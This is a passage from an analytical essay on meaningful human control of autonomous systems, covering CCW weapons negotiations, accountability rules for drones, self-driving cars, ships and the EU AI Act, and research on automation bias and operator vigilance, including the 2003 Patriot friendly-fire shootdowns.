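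This is a strong objection to approval for its own sake, and it suits the warship's gun well. But a certificate covers only the conditions that the testers thought of. Regulators had certified the 737 MAX with MCAS on board. Similarly, the drone might have passed every test on tanks before it encountered the refugees on the valley road. Someone still has to judge on the day whether conditions in the valley match those of the tests. Certification therefore seems more useful as part of meaningful human control than as a replacement for it, and Horowitz and Scharre's third condition already includes testing.

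### Is the standard too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude" and merely move the argument to the word "meaningful". Supporters can reply that the law often works with open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, and the law of war forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. Nobody can put a number on either standard, but people can still recognise clear violations, and the light-bulb case is a clear violation of meaningful human control.

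The comparison helps only in part. Courts have gradually made "reasonable" more definite by deciding a great many cases about careless drivers. They will see far fewer cases about autonomous weapons, and armed forces will keep much of the evidence secret.

The tracking condition has a deeper problem, because someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. If they are simply the commander's, a machine that carried out a massacre the commander wanted would be under meaningful human control. If they are the morally correct reasons, the condition requires the machine to behave well and is no longer about control. The law of war offers a workable answer, because it already obliges commanders to spare civilians, limit incidental harm and take precautions. A weapon that cannot respond to those reasons fails the condition, whatever the commander wants. There is no equally settled set of reasons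 for hiring software or cars.

The best answer to the charge of vagueness is probably to argue less about the phrase and more about the measures that would satisfy it. Human Rights Watch took this approach in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), telling governments that how they described control mattered more than what they called it.

### What governments want

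Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of "an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. In a joint paper submitted to the CCW (2025), some of these countries supported a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

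According to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China supported further work towards a mandate that everyone could accept, and Austria wanted negotiations on a new protocol.

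The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty with two limits. One, proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not be likely to break the law, for example by attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

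It would also allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one an hour later. A tank's status rarely changes, so a commander's decision about it stays valid for longer. The warship's gun would easily meet this limit when firing at missiles. Earlier drafts of the instrument included the limit, but the July 2026 version omitted it.

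### The negotiating text on human control

The draft that governments debated in the first days of September 2026 did contain detailed measures on control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from that session, lists four:

- a responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical
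- limits apply to such things as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
- only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters
- people are able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

These are close to the conditions the philosophers and engineers proposed. The chain of command helps with tracing, and the limits help keep the weapon's behaviour in line with the commander's reasons.

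Much of the argument that week was about word order. A December 2025 text from the CCW GGE on LAWS used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed changing this to "control and human judgment". In the new version, "human" describes only the judgment, so a software limit on where a weapon may fly could count as control. Britain supported the change for roughly this reason, arguing that lawful use requires more than the controls people exercise. Israel supported it because the old phrase could suggest that someone had to control the weapon continuously. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both words.

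Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. According to the machine-generated transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not usefully intervene. The ICRC replied, in effect, that the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can control its effects by choosing the place, time and target.

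That seems the right way to meet Singapore's objection, and it matches the reasoning about the warship's gun. It also makes the limits much more important, because they may be the only control left once the weapon is running. The ICRC therefore insisted that every weapon needed all the listed measures, even if the details varied. Canada thought states should choose measures to fit the circumstances and were not obliged to apply them all. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

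The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict and that it specified how people exercise them. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions and changes at the last minute.

Governments also agreed on less than the shared wording suggests. In a statement for the record, published by the UN, Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. Governments that want binding rules had accepted the same words as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

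The report's definition of the weapons leaves a further gap. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the definition as covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". As In den Bosch explained, a weapon falls outside the definition if people have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they have chosen only a class. The US directive makes the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

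The definition depends on what a system can do. It would probably cover a warship's gun that could shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself, but probably not software that cannot release a bomb until an officer clicks "approve", even if the officer sees only a score and has 20 seconds to decide. The rules on human control would then apply to the gun and not to the software, even though the gun is under better human control.

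### The decision of 21 November 2026

The treaty's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

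On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries undertook to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

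The decision moves governments from discussing elements of a text towards writing one, which is some progress after 12 years. But the consensus rule remains, so a binding treaty would need the agreement of states that have just refused to promise one. A non-binding text could still give armed forces a common list of measures to build into their weapons and training, though nobody could enforce it.

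The negotiators also have not settled whether autonomous weapons may target people at all. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on governments to return to a specific ban on such weapons.

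## Making the organisation the accountable operator

When one person watches forty delivery drones, software chooses the routes and decides when a drone should turn back, using settings that the delivery company picked weeks earlier. Many people in civil aviation think the company should answer for the flights, because it can change how the drones behave, which the person watching them mostly cannot do.

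### Operational control without a pilot

Airlines already work partly this way. The company holds operational control, the authority to start, conduct or end a flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an aircraft dispatcher monitors each flight and must cancel or redispatch it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. An FAA document in the Federal Register describes the dispatcher and captain as sharing "joint responsibility". The dispatcher can therefore call off a flight from an office, with no access to the aircraft's controls, although every airliner still has a captain aboard.

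Blanks and colleagues argue in their ASTM white paper that when software takes over most of the captain's work, a company can delegate authority to it through procedures that the regulator approves. The company remains accountable because it buys, configures and maintains the software and decides how to use it. They compare this to maintenance, where an airline can pay another firm to overhaul an engine but still answers for whether that firm followed the airline's approved procedures.

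Comparing a drone company's software to an airline's outsourced engine overhauls is helpful, but it somewhat understates how hard the software can be to check and replace. An airline can check an overhauled engine against a manual and send the next one to a different shop. A drone company may not know why its software chose one route over another, and it may be unable to replace the software without replacing the drones.

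Blanks and colleagues therefore attach conditions. The company needs to be able to oversee and guide the automation, have some transparency about how it makes decisions, and be able to configure it to follow the company's procedures. This extends to companies Billings's argument that captains should be able to command the machines they are accountable for.

Suppose the delivery company has promised the regulator that its drones will not cross a school playground at break times. It can keep that promise only if the software lets it close an area at certain hours. Transparency is harder to provide. If the company lowers the battery reserve from 25 to 15 percent to reach more customers, the route planner may start accepting longer detours, some of them over a motorway, even though nobody at the company chose to fly there. It seems fair to hold the company accountable for those flights if the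 manufacturer's manual or a simulation would have revealed the effect, and much less fair if nothing would have.

Contributors to the white paper included people from Wing and Wisk. Both companies develop highly automated aircraft and would benefit from rules that don't require a pilot for each aircraft, but the paper's conclusion would also make such companies accountable for more.

### Who may break a rule once there is no pilot?

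One of the delivery drones might meet a helicopter flying low along a river, and its safest way out might be to leave the area where the regulator allows the company to fly. A pilot in command could break the rule and explain why afterwards. The company has no such power, and a person watching forty drones might not notice the helicopter in time.

Blanks and colleagues suggest that the company could specify some emergency actions in advance and ask the regulator to approve them. For example, a drone might have permission to cross the boundary by up to 300 metres to avoid a crewed aircraft. It would probably do this better than a remote pilot, because it could react at once. But it would be following a more detailed rule rather than breaking one. Pre-approved actions would not help in an emergency that nobody foresaw, like the DC-10's loss of hydraulics in 1989.

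The white paper leaves open whether software could ever have the authority to ignore regulations or whether only a person should, and whether an aircraft might eventually need no pilot in command.

The regulator could let the software deviate from the rules in an unforeseen emergency and give the company the pilot's duty to explain the deviation, using the software's logs. But the company earns money from every completed delivery, so it could adjust the software to treat strong headwinds as an emergency, and one such setting would affect the whole fleet. The regulator would therefore need to see every deviation, whereas a conventional pilot has to report one only on request.

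### Four sets of rules

Lawmakers have begun to decide who should be accountable for particular kinds of autonomous system, but few of their rules are fully in effect.

The FAA published Part 108, its proposed rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, on 7 August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version entered White House review on 10 July 2026 and was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

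The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, but important parts depend on further regulations to take effect. Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for implementing the whole scheme.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026) gives 2032 as the target for a binding version.

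The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Articles 14 and 26 cover human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. These duties were originally due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to 16 months, so when a particular company must comply depends on the outcome.

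| Rules | Who directs the system | Who can stop it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone proposal | Software flies the drone; a flight coordinator gives it general commands | The flight coordinator, through the software | The company, with an operations supervisor as "final authority" |
| UK, with someone ready to drive | The car's self-driving feature | The person in the car, by taking over | An authorised company, for how the car drives |
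| UK, with nobody ready to drive | The car's self-driving feature, with a licensed company overseeing it | The licensed company, as far as the design allows | The authorised company for the driving, the licensed company for the oversight |
| Ships code | The crew, people ashore or the ship's own systems | The master, who may be ashore | The master and the shipping company |
| EU AI Act | The organisation using the system, within the provider's instructions | People whom that organisation assigns to oversee it | The provider for the design, the user organisation for the use |

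None of these rules makes the machine itself accountable. They differ mainly in how much they still expect from an individual.

### The supervisor and the coordinator

Part 108 would divide the remote pilot's job between a flight coordinator, who would watch the drones and intervene if necessary, and an operations supervisor, who would run the whole operation. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, the proposal makes the supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones.

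That is nearly the legal wording for a pilot in command, but it now applies to someone who may never look at a particular flight. A company with a package-delivery permit could have up to 100 drones. Its supervisor could have real control over training, staffing and the conditions in which the fleet flies, but could hardly control one drone in the seconds before a collision. The wording makes sense only if "final authority" means authority over the operation as a whole.

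The coordinator would be closer to the flights but not fly the drones by hand. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports complaints that limiting coordinators to high-level commands would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies that rely on skilled manual pilots. For a fleet of forty drones, that backstop was probably already weak, because nobody can hand-fly one drone while looking after 39 others. The complaint is much stronger for a pilot who inspects bridges with a single drone and can take over quickly.

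Manufacturers would have to publish the number of drones that one coordinator may handle, so the firm that knows the software best would do the fan-out calculation. But that firm also sells the drones, and a higher number makes them more attractive to buyers. The FAA would provide a partial check by evaluating each proposal to fly several drones individually, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

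### The protected person in the car

British law goes further in relieving the individual of responsibility. A "user-in-charge" is someone in a self-driving car who could take control but is not controlling it. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge generally commits no driving offence. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that this will usually be the manufacturer or developer that put the car forward for approval.

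The protection has limits. The user can still commit other offences and, as Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* notes, can lose the protection by using the car in a dangerous state. The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the user a set time to take over. The protection lasts only until that time runs out, and the car must be able to cope safely if the user doesn't respond.

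This nearly satisfies the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than they can carry, but it still depends on the length of the transition period. Ten seconds may be enough for someone who is watching the road but far too short for someone who is asleep.

Some cars will have no user-in-charge, for example when they travel empty or carry only passengers. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that such a car needs a licensed operator to oversee it, as well as an authorised entity. "Operator" here means the licence holder, not an employee at a screen. Suppose the car blocks a junction because its software misread a traffic light, then stays there for an hour because nobody at the control centre was watching. The authorised entity should answer for the software's mistake, and the licensed operator for the delay.

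### The master who may be ashore

Shipping has kept more of the old model. Kei (2026) says in *MASS Momentum* that the industry has moved from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones, with people aboard or on land.

In 2023, while governments were preparing the code, an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master would not have to be aboard but should have the means to intervene when necessary. Several people could serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time. A control centre in Norway could therefore hand a ship over to one in Singapore, and it would be clear throughout who was in command.

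Keeping a master for a ship is more realistic than keeping a pilot for each delivery drone, because ships usually move slowly enough for someone ashore to understand a developing problem and give an order. But in a narrow channel, or when the communications link fails, the master may have no more control than the drone coordinator, and the company's preparations will matter more than the master's rank.

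### Who chooses the human overseer?

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

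Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it appears to present a serious enough risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider. The Act leaves most safety rules for cars and aircraft to separate EU laws, and it does not apply to purely military systems.

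Suppose a bank uses software to reject loan applications and employs one clerk to check 400 rejections a day. If the clerk has no training and needs a manager's permission to reverse a decision, the bank has not met its duty, even if the clerk clicks through every case. A regulator could fault the bank's staffing without having to blame the clerk for any particular rejection.

Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, warns against using a human in the loop "to launder accountability". Cockburn proposes asking whether the person could competently and reliably change the outcome, and had the authority to do so. Articles 14 and 26 come fairly close to this standard, but they set no limit on how many cases one clerk can handle. Cockburn also notes that effective oversight has been difficult to achieve since engineers began automating control systems in the 1970s.

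### California's ban on one excuse

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot escape liability by claiming that the system did it autonomously. Without such a rule, a company might accept all these duties and still argue in court that the AI acted by itself.

The law is narrow. The injured person still has to prove the case, and the company can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another party was at fault. If a delivery drone hits a cyclist, the delivery company cannot simply blame the drone's decision, but it can blame the manufacturer, which can in turn blame the delivery company's settings.

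That limit seems sensible. AB 316 prevents a company from treating its own software as an independent wrongdoer, but it doesn't make the company liable for every accident involving AI. Courts must still decide how to divide liability between manufacturer and user.

### Does a company take enough care?

The main objection to organisational accountability is that it may leave nobody feeling personally responsible. The coordinator may assume the supervisor checked the weather limits, while the supervisor assumes the manufacturer's default settings are safe. If the company pays a fine after an accident, the cost falls largely on its owners, who may not have known about the problem.

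Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the US proposal as a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need an FAA airman or remote pilot certificate. The company would decide whether they were qualified.

Critics compared this with the rules for airline dispatchers. Pilot Institute pointed out that dispatchers need 200 hours of training and a certificate, and warned that drone companies might train their staff as little as possible (DroneXL, 2025). Pilot Institute sells drone training, so it has an interest in stricter rules, but others agree. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed dispatcher, objects that supervisors and coordinators would only have to be "familiar" with airspace restrictions, with no standard way of proving it. Duquette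 wants people in both roles to pass an exam and hold a certificate.

Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience with the type of drone they oversee. TTD, a federation of transport unions, calls this too low in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight"* (2025) and compares it with the 25-hour minimum on revenue flights in other commercial operations. TTD would go further than Duquette and hold remote pilots to the same standards as commercial pilots of crewed aircraft.

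A personal certificate could also protect a careful employee. Suppose a coordinator wants to ground the fleet because of gusty wind, but a manager wants the evening deliveries to go out. A certified coordinator can say that flying would put the certificate at risk and can point to a professional standard, which is a stronger position than that of a coordinator whose only qualification comes from the company. Making only the organisation accountable may therefore discourage people from using their authority.

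Punishing an individual often leaves the cause of an accident in place. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, although the company had designed the test. A drone coordinator cannot hire a second coordinator or change the battery settings, but making the company accountable puts pressure on the people who can.

The two approaches work well together in airlines. The company, the captain and the dispatcher each need a certificate, and US rules require the airline to name an accountable executive who controls its money and staff. Drone companies could use a lighter version of this system. A full pilot's licence would test some skills that coordinators never use, and Blanks and colleagues ask what an eyesight requirement would mean for an automated system. An exam on airspace, lost links and managing several drones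 at once would be more relevant.

Certificates cost money, and according to DLA Piper, industry groups already consider the proposal too burdensome for small businesses and public safety agencies. These operators also face much less danger of diluted responsibility. A farmer who owns a single spraying drone, supervises its use and watches it fly has nobody else to rely on. It would be reasonable to require more of companies with large fleets, where responsibility can be divided among more people.

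Even a large company may not know which of its employees the rules cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that Part 108 uses "operator" inconsistently, leaving it unclear what duties each person and department has. A retailer with a small drone division would have good reason to settle this before its first flight.

### Where the manufacturer's share begins

Suppose a delivery drone runs out of power and comes down on a cyclist. If the delivery company had set the battery reserve below the minimum in the manual, most people would hold the company responsible. If the battery gauge read ten points too high, they would probably blame the manufacturer. But suppose the manufacturer sent out a software update overnight that made the drones climb faster and use more power. The release notes mentioned the change, but nobody at the delivery company read them, so either company could have prevented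 the accident.

Blanks and colleagues ask whether the entity that created the automation or the one that configured it should be accountable. They lean towards the company that configures and runs it, but want the manufacturer to define the limits of what the automation can do. They also recommend that standards bodies set a clear boundary between the two.

The boundary is hard to set because software combines two kinds of safety work. Manufacturers traditionally showed that an aircraft's design was safe, and airlines made its daily use safe through procedures and training. When software decides whether to fly around a storm, part of the airline's procedure becomes part of the manufacturer's product. If the airline then wants to change the procedure after a near miss, it may have to wait for the manufacturer to rewrite the code.

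Part 108 would leave the company answerable for its drone flights but require manufacturers to test their drones, publish operating limits and collect flight data. Britain's rules for self-driving cars give the developer more responsibility, because an authorised entity answers for the driving itself. This difference is reasonable where a drone company chooses routes, weather limits and battery reserves but a car's user can do little except switch the feature on. It would be less reasonable if the drone company had bought a sealed system with no meaningful settings.

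Cockburn's rule that responsibilities should match "the technical reality of who can change what" is probably the best general guide. In the cyclist's case, the manufacturer could have tested the update's effect on battery life, and the delivery company could have tried the update on one drone before letting the other 39 fly. Their contract should specify who does which test, because otherwise each may reasonably think the other has done the testing.

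A written division of duties works only if someone enforces it. England's National Health Service (NHS) has one safety standard for the makers of digital health technology and another for the organisations that use it. Yet Cockburn cites research finding that only 25.6 percent of the digital technologies in use at NHS organisations were fully assured.

When one company both builds and operates the machine, this dispute mostly disappears, at least for outsiders. Wing, for example, develops and operates its own delivery drones. But a rule that worked only for such companies would make it harder for a small delivery firm to buy drones from someone else.

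An injured person should not have to wait for compensation while two companies argue over who is responsible for a software update. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* says that after a crash with no user-in-charge, liability could fall on the licensed operator, the authorised entity or possibly an insurer. Britain had already dealt with part of this problem in a 2018 law, under which the insurer of a self-driving car generally compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim is paid sooner, and the dispute is left to the companies, which have the logs and lawyers needed to resolve it.

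## Disputed point: can a person supervise a capable machine well enough

Preventing harm from an autonomous system often depends on a person who watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. The drone coordinator, the crew beside the warship's gun and the clerk checking loan rejections all have this job. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision since the 1940s, and most of their results are discouraging. Some remedies help, but mostly in conditions easier than those operators face at work.

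### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem, based mainly on industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators get the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent a year watching a computer do this may have become a beginner again. People also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were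 relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check them. If the computer weighs more measurements than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

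Bainbridge's paper relies mostly on reasoning rather than experiment. If a machine can stop cheaply and safely, nobody has to take over, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for such cases. The argument is strongest for machines like aircraft, which someone has to keep under control while they are failing. Better automation can make this harder, because an operator who takes over once a year gets less practice than one who does so every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

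### Attention fades

Bainbridge based her claim about watching on research that Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War, after British radar operators had missed submarines. Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the normal distance. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

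Bainbridge concluded from vigilance studies such as Mackworth's that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. That overstates Mackworth's result, since the tired observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals. But those signals came every two or three minutes on average, while an airline pilot may fly for years before an autopilot makes a dangerous mistake. A two-hour laboratory test cannot reproduce such a long wait.

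An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Carmakers have a similar problem with partly automated cars, some of which check that the driver is holding the wheel. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews with 103 Tesla users, who said such checks were easy to misunderstand or get round.

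### Accepting a wrong answer

An operator can also accept a machine's mistake while looking directly at it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured this automation bias in a military setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing.

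People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group's higher rate as a beginner's overconfidence, in which people with limited knowledge think they understand AI but do not yet recognise its limits.

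The experiment is less alarming than it sounds. Its figures combine good advice with bad, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, so its percentages describe that time rather than today. The curve may still hold, but many people will have moved to a different point on it.

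Most machines in use are right far more often than this adviser was, which may make people less careful. A 2016 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a machine may therefore weaken the human check on it.

### Taking over late

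People who do notice a fault still have to work out what is happening. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. In a 2014 driving-simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. At motorway speed, a car travels about a kilometre in that time.

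*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a driver and a car to divide the steering. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 kilometres an hour. On each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle, and the driver had to prevent a crash. In half the drives, control was "traded", so either the car or the driver steered, and the driver took over by applying a small force to the wheel. In the other half, control was "shared", so both could apply force at once and the driver could feel how the car was steering.

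Drivers reacted much faster with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured reactions. With shared control, they counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the car's, which might happen if the driver was just holding the wheel firmly. The drivers also knew that the automation was unreliable, and it failed on every drive, so they had more reason to stay alert than the owner of a car with reliable automation. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary.

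Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may give a stronger sense of control. A manufacturer may learn little about drivers' actual control by asking them whether they feel in control.

### When the machine is better than its supervisor

Adding a person can make a machine's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone.

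That average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than leaving the AI alone. One of the studies they pooled found both patterns, using the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
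| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. The people judging hotel reviews did much better with the AI's help, but they overruled it badly enough to score four points below the AI alone. This bears directly on operator authority, because a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they analysed. As machines improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

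The AI systems in that analysis are now outdated. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall loss, which suggested that the problem might be fading. Newer evidence does not support this. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents gathered results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the much smaller set of results that included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern closely matches their earlier one.

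The machine is not always better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) develops a method for comparing a person, an AI and the two together, and applies it to a randomised trial of a risk score for judges setting bail. The score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with an algorithm would have made them less accurate.

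The pooled results are serious evidence against giving people the final say over routine decisions that a machine makes better. They are weaker evidence against emergency vetoes. A veto may be meant for the one case in which the machine is about to do something terrible, and that case barely affects an average over hundreds of ordinary ones.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank, attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

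The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had seemed to the crew to be working normally.

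The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to The Cove, an Australian Army education site, the software classified aircraft by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent, using criteria broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world. The battery was also in what FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode", which meant that it lacked its normal communications with other units, not that it fired by itself.

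Three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 444*, the crew had 60 seconds to decide. Either would be enough time to fire, but little time to find out over poor communications whether a friendly aircraft was in the area.

The US Central Command inquiry found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004), and nobody faced charges or discipline. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that several factors had contributed to the accident.

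A Defense Science Board task force (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked for wider causes. It found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

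With those numbers, trusting even very good software is dangerous. If, hypothetically, it mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would show 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about four out of five missile symbols would be wrong.

Some operators had already seen the software make mistakes. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that its screens showed missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. But the officers may not have been well prepared to catch such errors. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had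 warned of this kind of decay, although the Army's training priorities seem to have caused at least part of it.

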